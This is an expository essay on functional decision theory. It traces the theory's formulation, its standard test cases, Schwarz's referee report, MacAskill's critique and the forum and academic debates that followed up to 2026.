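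Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor that reached philosophers. *New paper* (2017), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that TDT made the mistake of conditioning on observations, which Dai's agent never does. FDT covers much of what the versions of UDT have in common, with fewer philosophical commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) made the full case for FDT in *Functional Decision Theory*, which they revised in 2018. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented a narrower case, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, at a workshop in Seattle.

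### Choosing the output of a function

Suppose two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, add 6288 and 1048. Both show 7336, though neither causes the other to do so, and if the sum were different, both would show a different number. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, which holds when two physical systems compute the same function and so both depend on its output. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, because choosing a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

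They define FDT by changing a standard formula for CDT:

CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is the expected value, V is the value of the outcome to the agent, and x is what she has observed. P is her probability distribution, and G is her graph of what depends on what. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged.

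A causal agent sets her physical act, so a prediction made yesterday stays as it was. A functional agent sets the output of her decision function, and an accurate prediction changes with it. The two agents also use observations differently. The causal agent discards the possibilities that x rules out. The functional agent, like Dai's, uses x only to identify which output she is choosing. (The authors actually prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as Dai's revised agent does, but say that this makes no difference to their cases.)

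FDT is more than a new route to EDT's answers. In an example from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The prediction doesn't depend on her decision function, so under FDT she takes both boxes too. Less clear-cut cases require a general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm. FDT lacks one, as William MacAskill also argued in his 2019 critique. Pearl explained how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the logical arrows in G. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

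### Three test cases

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Unstable; may flee | Stay | Stay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

**Death in Damascus.** You meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. He chose his destination yesterday after predicting yours perfectly, and you survive only if you and he are in different cities. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, survival is worth $1,000.

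If you are 90% sure that you will stay, you are also 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, and under CDT you treat his location as fixed. Staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But once you plan to flee, you expect him in Aleppo, so staying looks better.

James Joyce's solution is to keep revising your beliefs until neither option looks better. If p is your probability of staying, that happens when

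1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1

so p = 0.5005. Joyce then permits either choice. If you pick by tossing a mental coin with those odds, which Death can also predict, you waste $1 almost half the time and die every time. EDT and FDT both value staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1, so you stay.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a sharper version. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 you can buy a random coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Buying it gives you an even chance of survival, worth $499 after the cost. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she always values at least one of staying and fleeing at $500 or more. She therefore doesn't buy the coin, and she dies.

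**Transparent Newcomb.** Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem has two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees both full. Taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, so the agent two-boxes under both CDT and EDT.

A functional agent asks what her function should return when it sees two full boxes. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent would take both boxes if she found box B empty. Then

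V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows functional decision theory leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million in the other box. To make this choice easier to accept, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. The payoffs have the same structure, but many people who would take both boxes think the hitchhiker should pay. This shows that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, but not which one to give up.

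**XOR blackmail.** Soares and Benja Fallenstein published this case in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. ("XOR" is the logician's "exactly one of".)

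Once the letter arrives, paying would be proof that the house is sound, and refusing would be proof that it is infested. Under EDT she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. Under CDT she refuses, because paying does nothing about termites. Under FDT, she compares the two responses from before the letter came. If the chance of termites is 10%, a payer loses $100,000 on average to termites and another 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 to the predictor, while a refuser loses only the $100,000. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges the payer $1,000 even when she has termites, although she would get no letter then. The ranking is the same.)

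### Schwarz's report

A philosophy journal sent Yudkowsky and Soares's paper to Schwarz, who recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision. Schwarz normally doesn't publish his referee reports, but he published most of this one to explain why two well-known outsiders were having trouble persuading academic philosophers.

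Schwarz kept his disagreement with FDT separate from his reasons for not recommending publication. "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers", he wrote. He most disliked FDT's advice on blackmail. If paying a blackmailer $1 once would save you from ruin, he thinks you should pay. An agent who follows FDT refuses because blackmailers are less likely to target someone who would refuse, but she is already being blackmailed. Schwarz admitted that this was not much of an objection.

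Schwarz also invented a case, Procreation, in which FDT's followers do badly. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist, even miserably, so if he follows FDT he has children and is miserable. A causal agent in his place would have no children and avoid that misery. Schwarz also suggested that anyone who wants to build agents who resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins can give causal agents some pride and some concern for others, without changing their decision theory.

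His complaints about the paper itself were more technical.

Schwarz could not tell whether FDT was a rival to CDT or a version of it. Much of the paper seems to accept CDT's question, what would happen if the agent chose this act, and to answer it differently. It seems to hold that someone looking at an empty box would find a million in it if she took only that box. A causal decision theorist with an odd view of the word "if" could agree. Elsewhere the question is instead what would happen if FDT recommended the act. If FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmail, for example, probably nobody blackmails the agent, so she never gets to refuse. Schwarz advised keeping only the second formulation. A commenter on LessWrong's *desirable dispositions and rational actions* also described Yudkowsky's theory as "more-or-less causal decision theory" with different counterfactuals.

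The paper also didn't explain how to suppose that a function gives an output it cannot give. Schwarz wondered why the agent must suppose something impossible, when she could suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses the act. The paper had rejected a similar idea, in which she imagines using a different function, because the predictor is modelling the function she really has. This reason doesn't obviously answer Schwarz, since if she were a different kind of person, the predictor would have modelled that person.

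He next criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's use of a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if she were maximising expected utility. They wrote that Joyce's theorem for CDT also covers FDT. But Joyce assumes that when an agent supposes an act, her probabilities remain coherent and she is then certain of performing it. The first assumption may fail when the supposition is impossible, and the second fails in cases of blackmail.

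Schwarz also questioned their claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. They limited this claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They saw that fairness was hard to define. If someone punishes everyone who acts as a copy of the functional agent does, she always loses, although the punishment depends only on what people do. The comparison is also affected by the kind of dependence involved. EDT will often win if the relevant dependence is evidential, and if it is subjunctive, a causal decision theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair. Schwarz could see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but thought it was tailored to FDT.

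Schwarz also found no mention in the paper of Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory or the proposal in David Gauthier's 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, both of which he thought FDT closely resembled.

Finally, Schwarz called the criticism of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". Defenders of EDT had already argued that the medical cases used against it would have to be very unusual, and most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT recommends the wrong choice in Ahmed's case. Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that a causal agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same. "Who says that?" Schwarz asked. When he imagines someone taking one box, he imagines her decision function producing that choice.

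Schwarz still said that the paper made a significant point and could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. He denied that it failed because its authors were outsiders or ignored obscure academic standards. The main problem, he said, was that the presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be". The version they posted online still contains a small example of this. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000. If he has a 0.09% chance of mistakenly targeting someone who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the demand, so a functional agent refuses. They add that she pays if the error rate is 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.

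### Replies on LessWrong

By January 2019, LessWrong readers were arguing about the report in an open thread, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. The person who started the discussion chose not to reply on Schwarz's blog, partly because lobbying a referee might bias how he judged later papers. This was considerate, but it kept the objections from Schwarz, who was best placed to answer them.

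The main objection was that Schwarz's cases could not happen. On this view, if the blackmailer only targets people who will pay, nobody can be both a refuser and a victim, and it doesn't matter how a theory performs in an impossible situation. Other readers pointed out that Schwarz was discussing a reliable but fallible blackmailer, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had said their agent should refuse even then. Such a blackmailer can target a refuser by mistake, and FDT then tells her to accept ruin.

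The most ambitious reply came from a reader called dxu, who questioned Schwarz's assumption that how you got into a situation is irrelevant once you are in it. dxu argued that when "you" receive the blackmail letter, you might be the real person or only a hypothetical version whose behaviour the blackmailer is considering. If you refuse, you are probably the hypothetical one, and you have spared the real person the letter. Another reader found it hard to see how someone could be unsure whether she exists. This reader added that if the idea was instead that predictors create conscious simulations of people, CDT might also support refusing, because a simulated person's refusal could cause the blackmailer to leave the real person alone. When a commenter raised dxu's argument on Schwarz's blog, Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself. He could see what dxu probably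 meant but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

A later LessWrong post reworked Procreation so that the father always follows the same theory as his child. Functional agents are still miserable, but most causal agents are never born. This shows how much the comparison depends on what one holds fixed, which was the point of Schwarz's complaint about "outperforming".

Some readers sided with Schwarz. One thought it premature to blame the paper's failure on philosophers' inability to question their assumptions, since its authors had never stated the metaphysics dxu was relying on. Another said a rejection with an explanation was at least better than the norm.

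### Fisher and Spohn

Gauthier held in *Morals by Agreement* that a disposition to choose is rational if no other disposition would lead to choices with higher expected utility. Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* tries to repair this view. It places a "critical point" in each problem, the last time before the choice when the agent's dispositions would naturally have been forming. The rational act is the one that comes from the best disposition to have had at that point. In Newcomb's problem, the critical point comes before the predictor's visit, so the agent should take one box. Fisher doubts that intuitions can decide between his theory and CDT, and argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

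Yudkowsky knew about Fisher's article long before the FDT paper. During the early discussions of TDT, a LessWrong reader linked to it and said it had taken 15 minutes to find. Yudkowsky answered that Fisher was heading in the same direction but wasn't quite there. He thought Fisher's critical point would come too late if the predictor had examined the world before the agent was born. The reader replied that Fisher puts the critical point before the first events in the story. Yudkowsky's stronger objection was that Fisher needs a further theory to pick the best disposition, whereas a timeless agent simply makes the right choice when the time comes. That difference is real, and a paragraph on it would have met Schwarz's complaint. The posted paper cites a 1994 article by Gauthier among other related work but doesn't mention Fisher.

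It does cite Wolfgang Spohn, whose 2012 article in *Synthese* argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Spohn proposes that an agent's model of her situation should include the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead to her act. In Newcomb's problem, the model has a node for her intention, with arrows to both her act and the prediction. If she decides at that node, a reliable prediction will match her decision.

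Forum readers noticed how similar Spohn's intention nodes are to Yudkowsky's logical nodes. In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, one could swap their labels without changing any arrows. But an intention is a state of a particular person, who could have had a different one, while a logical node stands for a mathematical fact. This lets FDT connect two agents who arrived at the same decision procedure independently, with no causal link between them, but it also requires the impossible suppositions that Schwarz complained about. On Newcomb's problem alone, Spohn gets the forum's answer without such suppositions, provided that one accepts an intention as a cause of a prediction made earlier. Forum readers disagreed about whether that was still CDT.

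### The paper that got in

In November 2019, MIRI added a note to its announcement that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version of the workshop paper. It appeared in May 2020 with the authors' names reversed. The 2017 abstract said that both leading theories face "fatal counterexamples", but the published version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), dropped "fatal".

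| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Levinstein and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Over 32 pages | 30 journal pages |
| Works cited | 47 | 21 in the accepted manuscript, plus redacted ones |
| Main cases | Newcomb (opaque and transparent), smoking lesion, Parfit's hitchhiker, blackmail | Death in Damascus and variants, XOR blackmail |
| Claim for FDT | Appears superior in all fair problems | Right in the main cases; full theory to follow |
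| Rivals | Pearl's CDT, with shorter discussions of other versions | Pearl's formula, with Joyce's account of deliberation in detail |
| Authors | Two MIRI researchers | A decision theorist from Rutgers and Illinois, and a MIRI researcher |

The accepted paper relies less on contested judgements. It leaves out transparent Newcomb and ordinary blackmail, two of the cases where Schwarz had found FDT's advice "insane". Levinstein and Soares concede that Newcomb's problem cannot settle the matter because intuitions about it are so divided, and start from cases they expect most readers to agree on.

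They also consider more carefully how a causal decision theorist might reply. They grant that some version of CDT might allow the agent to buy Ahmed's coin, so they add their own case. An agent may stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or climb Mount Olympus. Surviving in either city is worth $1,000 and dying there is worth nothing. The climb is expensive, but anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk to the gods, so dying there is worth $500 overall and surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, Olympus pays less than either city, so a standard causal agent never climbs. A functional agent knows that Death will be wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets $500. In a footnote, they name Spohn's theory as the one possible exception among versions of CDT.

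Levinstein and Soares even include an alleged counterexample to FDT, Joyce's "murder lesion" case, in which a citizen wonders whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot and certain to miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0. Levinstein and Soares assume that the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's decision procedure. When the procedure is in control, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends shooting. They admit that the story could be filled in differently and that this might change the answer. Their analysis therefore shows that a defender of FDT can model the problem without contradiction, but not that FDT has a unique answer to it.

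Levinstein's training as a philosopher may well have helped FDT get into print, but two papers are too few to show that it did. The reports on the accepted paper are private, and nobody has named the journal that rejected the other one. The definition of fair problems that Schwarz quotes is worded differently in the version now online, so he refereed a slightly different text. Levinstein was already a co-author in March 2017, so the accepted paper did not begin as a response to Schwarz's report.

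Comparing the two papers rules out some simple explanations for why only one was accepted. The rejected paper did not lack references, since its posted version cites more than twice as many works as the accepted one. Neither paper cites Fisher, and Soares is an author of both. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in their abstract and conclusion that FDT lacks a theory of impossible suppositions, so that gap did not make it unpublishable. Their tone was not especially meek either, since they call CDT's view of dependence "hopelessly impoverished" in the accepted manuscript. But they make no claim about representation theorems and do not rest their case on a definition of fairness, so two of Schwarz's complaints would not have applied to them.

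## The public dispute over functional decision theory, 2019 to 2026

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong in 2019, before MIRI announced that a journal had accepted Levinstein and Soares's paper. Carl Shulman, who had earlier compared the polls on Newcomb's problem, suggested the post as a quick way to find out why so many forum readers took the theory seriously when academic decision theorists did not. MacAskill apologised for being sloppier than he would be in a philosophy paper, called himself "not much of a decision theorist", and warned that he would probably have no time for the comments.

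He had shown a draft to Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, and answered two of Demski's remarks in the finished post. Demski then posted his notes on the draft below the post, so readers could see both his criticisms and how the author had responded to them.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's main objection is that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each option would give her should take the option with the highest utility. One would expect every decision theory to agree with this, since she has no probabilities to weigh.

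You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and put nothing in Left if she predicted you would take Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Her note says she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

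MacAskill puts no figure on burning to death, so suppose it is as bad for you as losing $1 billion. Suppose also that the predictor was asking what you would do on seeing the bomb. If your policy is to take Left, she almost always leaves that box empty and you pay nothing. You burn only if she makes a mistake, so the expected cost is

10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁵

If your policy is to take Right, she almost always plants the bomb and you pay the $100.

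| | Cost of Left | Cost of Right |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, before the prediction | $10⁻¹⁵ | $100 |
| The act, after seeing the bomb | $1,000,000,000 | $100 |

Neither side disputes these numbers. Under FDT you choose by the first row and take Left, while under CDT and EDT you choose by the second and take Right. Left is the better policy unless burning is worse for you than losing $10²⁶.

The same division affects the old argument about who ends up rich. Among all the people the predictor examines, those who would take Left do better by about $100. But nearly everyone who actually sees a bomb is the sort to take Right, and the few who see one and take Left do far worse than the rest.

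Some readers thought that the horror of the example was influencing people's judgments too much. One suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If the predictor is wrong one time in a hundred, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs about $100. Once you see the fine in the box, Left costs $1,000 and Right still costs $100. The disagreement remains, but taking Left no longer looks mad.

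Others attacked the principle. Anyone who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs will refuse to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once she is safely in the city. A MIRI employee added a bet on a fair coin, in which you win $2 or lose $1. You can back out after losing, but the predictor pays you after a win only if it predicts that you would have paid after a loss. People who would pay make

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

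per bet on average, and people who obey Guaranteed Payoffs make nothing. This is a small counterfactual mugging, so it won't move anyone who already refuses Omega, but it does put a price on the principle.

### Demski's reply and Dai's concession

Demski answered that a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he called its "construction". The construction of Bomb includes the simulation and the predictor's error rate, which together give each possible outcome a probability. Demski judges an agent's policy by its expected value under those probabilities. On this view, someone who takes Left and burns made a good bet and was unlucky, like a gambler who loses at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour.

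Demski thought UDT illustrated this better than FDT did. One can draw Bomb as a single-player game tree that branches at each chance event and each choice. The updateless agent picks the plan with the highest expected value at the start of the tree. Game theorists often also require a plan to be the best one from every later point, but UDT drops that requirement. Guaranteed Payoffs amounts to keeping that requirement at the points where the agent has nothing left to learn. The tree needs no impossible suppositions and no separate definition of a fair problem, since it cannot represent a predictor who punishes people for their theory. Demski admitted that Yudkowsky and Soares had "dropped the ball" by not including a setting like this.

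MacAskill had already objected to a shorter version of the idea. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tried both and preferred hummus. He thought an agent who goes by her prior probabilities would still choose avocado. This is a misreading. If you began with a 60% chance of preferring avocado, and the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and the other 0, the policy "always avocado" has an expected value of 0.6. The policy "whichever I turn out to prefer" has an expected value of 1, so an updateless agent eats the hummus.

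Demski's standard is clear, but someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs can agree that Left is the best plan at the start of the tree and still ask why that matters to a person who is already past that point. The MIRI employee conceded that going from considering what lies downstream of you to considering everything needs a justification, and said the case for it "hasn't been as compelling as I'd like it to be".

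Wei Dai conceded more. He thought one version of the Bomb argument works against UDT, at least for human beings, depending on what the simulated you sees. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, it takes Left. If you then see a bomb, the predictor must have made a mistake and you must be the real person, so under UDT you take Right, as intuition suggests.

If the simulation sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about herself, here and now, can take Right because her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and Left will burn her if she is real. UDT does not allow for this preference, but Dai thought it plausible that people have such preferences, and he later included the problem in a list of puzzles. Another reader objected that even she would commit to Left if she could do so before opening her eyes. Dai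 agreed, but he did not know how to answer her if she replied that she had made no such commitment. He did not extend this concession to AI, because he saw no reason to give an AI selfish values of this kind.

### Predictors that do not run your algorithm

MacAskill argued that in most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor would not be running anything like your algorithm. She might rely on nationality, for example, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT's followers would then take both boxes, as they would if she looked only at eye colour. He thought this removed most of the theory's appeal, since the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

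Several readers accepted that FDT recommends taking both boxes here, but denied that this counted against FDT. An Englishwoman who knows the predictor's method knows that box B is empty whatever she does, and one reader noted that she might take both boxes under EDT as well. This answer works well for nationality, because people generally know their own, but less well if the predictor looks for a gene that the agent cannot check. EDT then favours taking one box and FDT favours taking both, so one-boxers have to decide which kind of connection between choice and prediction matters to them.

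The objection also applies to Parfit's hitchhiker, a case that defenders of FDT like to use. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, pointed out that a human driver judges the hitchhiker by things like facial expressions and doesn't run the hitchhiker's algorithm. Taken literally, FDT may therefore not tell the hitchhiker to pay.

MacAskill's third objection concerns the boundary between a correlation and a prediction. In his first case, a physical trait both inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in box B. Under FDT, you should take both boxes. In the second case, another agent looks at the trait and puts the money there, and FDT's defenders will presumably want you to take one box. Between these are cases in which the agent only dimly understands what it is doing, so at some point a tiny change must reverse the advice.

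Demski and others replied that every theory of choice has such reversals. A traveller who wants the cheaper of two hotels may switch when one price drops by a cent, but she loses almost nothing if she picks the wrong one at that point. By contrast, if a prediction either depends on your algorithm or doesn't, the value of taking one box can jump by $1,000,000 at the boundary between the two cases.

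An agent can smooth out the jump by assigning probability w to the hypothesis that the prediction depends on her decision. If she otherwise expects box B to be empty, taking one box is worth w × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. The two are equal at w = 0.001, and above that she takes one box.

That only helps if there is a fact for w to be about, which MacAskill denied in his fourth objection. He imagined a foreign calculator identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if it means the opposite, the calculator computes what ours does. MacAskill thought nothing physical about the calculators settles which is true, and so nothing physical settles whether a predictor has run *your* algorithm. He also worried that one physical process may count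 as running many algorithms. If part of the US economy happened to run the agent's algorithm, a different choice by her would come with a different economy.

Demski agreed that FDT still lacked an account of this. He replied that a Bayesian's probabilities are also partly a matter of interpretation, but conceded that "greater indeterminacy is still worse". He also thought he would need facts about which computation a system is running for other purposes, such as judging whether an organism is suffering.

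### Right acts and useful procedures

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT was that it gets the most utility. MacAskill found that they meant several different things by this. Sometimes they meant that people who follow FDT do better over their lives, sometimes that these people would do better on average if a problem were repeated, and sometimes that these people do better in possible worlds other than their own.

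He sorted these out using moral philosophy's distinction between a *criterion of rightness*, which is a standard for judging acts, and a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing them. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she will play better if she follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than if she thinks only of checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by keeping her promises out of habit than by calculating the consequences each time.

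CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. MacAskill thought that Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly describing a good procedure for making decisions, in which case FDT is not a rival to either theory. He also thought that FDT would not be the best procedure everywhere. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow a different procedure. He thought the best procedure for a human brain would be a collection of shortcuts that looked like none of the three theories.

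He preferred what he called global CDT, which applies the causal standard separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else that can be assessed. On this view, confessing may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the best sort of person to be is one who stays silent, because other people can often tell what someone is like and will treat them accordingly.

This clears up part of the dispute. MacAskill can say that taking Right is the rational act in Bomb and that it would have been better to be someone who takes Left. Demski can accept the calculation behind each statement. They still disagree about whether the merits of the policy give you any reason to take Left when you can see the bomb. Demski thought the levels should agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy takes the best action. He criticized CDT and EDT because their followers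 would often choose to run FDT in later problems, whereas a follower of FDT would choose to keep it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the benefits of a deliberative procedure make it rational to follow that procedure, even against one's preferences at the time. Andreou examines arguments that they do in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Someone can therefore accept MacAskill's distinction and still side with Demski.

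The two sides disagree even about which decision procedure an agent should adopt. A causal agent who rewrites her own code today can influence only later predictions. Forum writers call the procedure she would adopt "Son-of-CDT". A commenter on *Can you control the past* explained that, in Newcomb's problem, an agent following it takes one box if the predictor examined her after the rewrite and both boxes if it examined her before. An agent who follows FDT takes one box either way, provided that the predictor modelled her decision function. Choosing a procedure on causal grounds therefore leads to something close to FDT but not identical to it.

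### New objections and a repair in 2026

LessWrong's list of posts linking to MacAskill's critique has entries from every year between 2019 and 2026. The dispute intensified again on 29 June 2026, when the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Much of the post repeats earlier criticism. It reproduces MacAskill's Bomb and calculator examples, repeats his complaint about "most utility", and quotes Schwarz's denial that causal decision theorists have to imagine the impossible.

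Bentham's Bulldog added an argument against replacing impossible suppositions with statistics. If the agent asks what she would expect to find on learning that her algorithm chooses one box, she will take one box even when the predictor only checks for a gene. She will also give up harmless smoking if a lesion causes both the urge to smoke and bad health, which is the mistake FDT's defenders attribute to EDT. If she counts only her correlations with other algorithms, one can change the story so that an algorithm checks for the lesion and makes her ill. MacAskill had already used a similar device, an agent who looks at a trait, but not to block this repair.

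Another new case puts everyone in the world to sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time will wake you only if he predicts that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. If waking is worth W to you and the leg and the pain together cost L, then

V(cut) = 0.999 × (W − L)

V(refuse) = 0.001 × W

Cutting is the better policy whenever W is more than about 1.001 times L. But when the day comes, you have been awake for thirty years and will stay awake whatever you do. The problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, but the long delay makes it harder to feel that you still owe the predictor anything.

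Bentham's Bulldog also wrote that only one academic decision theorist, Levinstein, accepts FDT, and corrected the number to zero on learning that Levinstein does not. Levinstein still finds the theory useful. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) cite FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory as theories that give the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem. They think something is wrong with EDT, but conclude that Newcomb's problem cannot show what it is.

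LessWrong readers voted the critique down to −13, and many of their replies, like the critique, repeated old arguments. Bentham's Bulldog had answered the suggestion that he might be the predictor's simulation by saying he knows he isn't, because he is conscious and one can stipulate that the simulation is not. One of the better replies was that if he can detect this difference, it can influence his choice, so the simulation is a poor guide to what he will do. This counts against the stipulation, though a predictor might forecast people well without simulating them at all. On Bentham's Bulldog's own site, readers argued about whether one wrong answer in a trillion trillion cases can refute a theory. One said that by this standard CDT fails in almost every case, since its followers nearly always pay the $100.

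The most substantial reply was *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, posted on 3 July by someone who claimed to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist. The author gives up on saying when two algorithms are really the same. A pragmatic agent starts from the act that CDT recommends and looks for processes elsewhere that match her own decision function f once she relabels the inputs and outputs. A process g matches under a relabelling φ if

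g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that matters to the decision. With MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the sums alone and reverses the sign of the answers, so the agent need not ask what the foreign minus sign means. She establishes a match by ordinary methods, such as reading code, searching for inputs on which the two processes differ, or putting a supposed predictor through randomised trials. She weights each match by the probability that it is genuine, and departs from CDT only if she expects to gain. Nobody has found a match with the US economy that anyone could exploit, so she ignores that possibility.

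This improves on the replies of 2019, which mostly asked critics to wait for a theory. The weighting also removes the jump in value that MacAskill identified in his third objection. The author accepts that the advice changes along the series of predictors. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, usually takes both if it is a shrewd human judge, and takes one if it runs a full simulation. If she can detect whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality. A drawback is that two agents with the same beliefs about the boxes may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches. The author also admits that a predictor could defeat the theory by rewarding agents for their second-best choice.

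The same post compares Bomb to a ransomware attack in which the criminal encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that it will pay $100 to get the data back. As with other blackmail, refusing is the better policy, but a company that refuses loses its data if he has misjudged it. "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", the author writes, adding that the word "rational" does not settle which is correct. The comparison makes choosing Left easier to understand, but a real company also has reason to refuse in order to deter future criminals, and MacAskill removed that reason from Bomb by stipulating that you are alone in the universe.

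The link to game theory had also been made before. In an exchange MIRI published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent suggested that FDT might be a way of clarifying ambiguous games, which standard methods would then solve correctly.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* discusses Schwarz's demon, who leaves committed one-boxers with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. The post adds a second demon who reverses the rewards. If the two demons are equally likely, their effects cancel out, and only problems like Newcomb's original one distinguish the theories. This argument is new to the dispute, but it assumes the demons are equally likely without the information about the world that Schwarz had asked for.

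### Commitment theory

Elias Schmied suggested on 8 July that the forum's writers should stop calling it rational to take Left. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, he leaves the question of which acts are rational to decision theory and renames the rest of the forum's project "commitment theory". Its subject is the "great commitment", a resolution made now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He rewrote Bomb so that the predictor clearly asks what you would do on seeing the bomb, and replaced the $100 cost of taking Right with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. His protagonist reaches for the glitter bomb but finally takes Left out of loyalty to her past self.

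Schmied separates acts from commitments, as MacAskill did, and the loyalty resembles resolute choice. Schmied mainly adds an argument that global CDT does not go far enough. Omega's coin is deterministic, so if it came up tails, heads was never possible. Once you know it came up tails, a causal assessment of your dispositions gives no weight to what you would have won on heads, but the great commitment still requires you to pay.

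Kenny Easwaran, who had written about the traveller, the beggar and the god in 2007, replied on Schmied's blog that CDT and FDT are both right but answer different questions, one about acts and the other about algorithms, much like act and rule utilitarianism. Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He said that a causal agent who makes the great commitment becomes Son-of-CDT, and that FDT takes the agent's algorithm as fixed and compares its possible outputs, rather than comparing algorithms. Schmied replied to the first point that nobody has predicted human beings closely enough, before they made the commitment, for the difference between Son-of-CDT and FDT to matter to them.

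Other readers would take Right to avoid burning. One was "quite sure" that he would commit to not dying even now, with no boxes in front of him. He presumably considers burning worse than losing $10²⁶, which would make taking Right the better policy for him as well as the better act.

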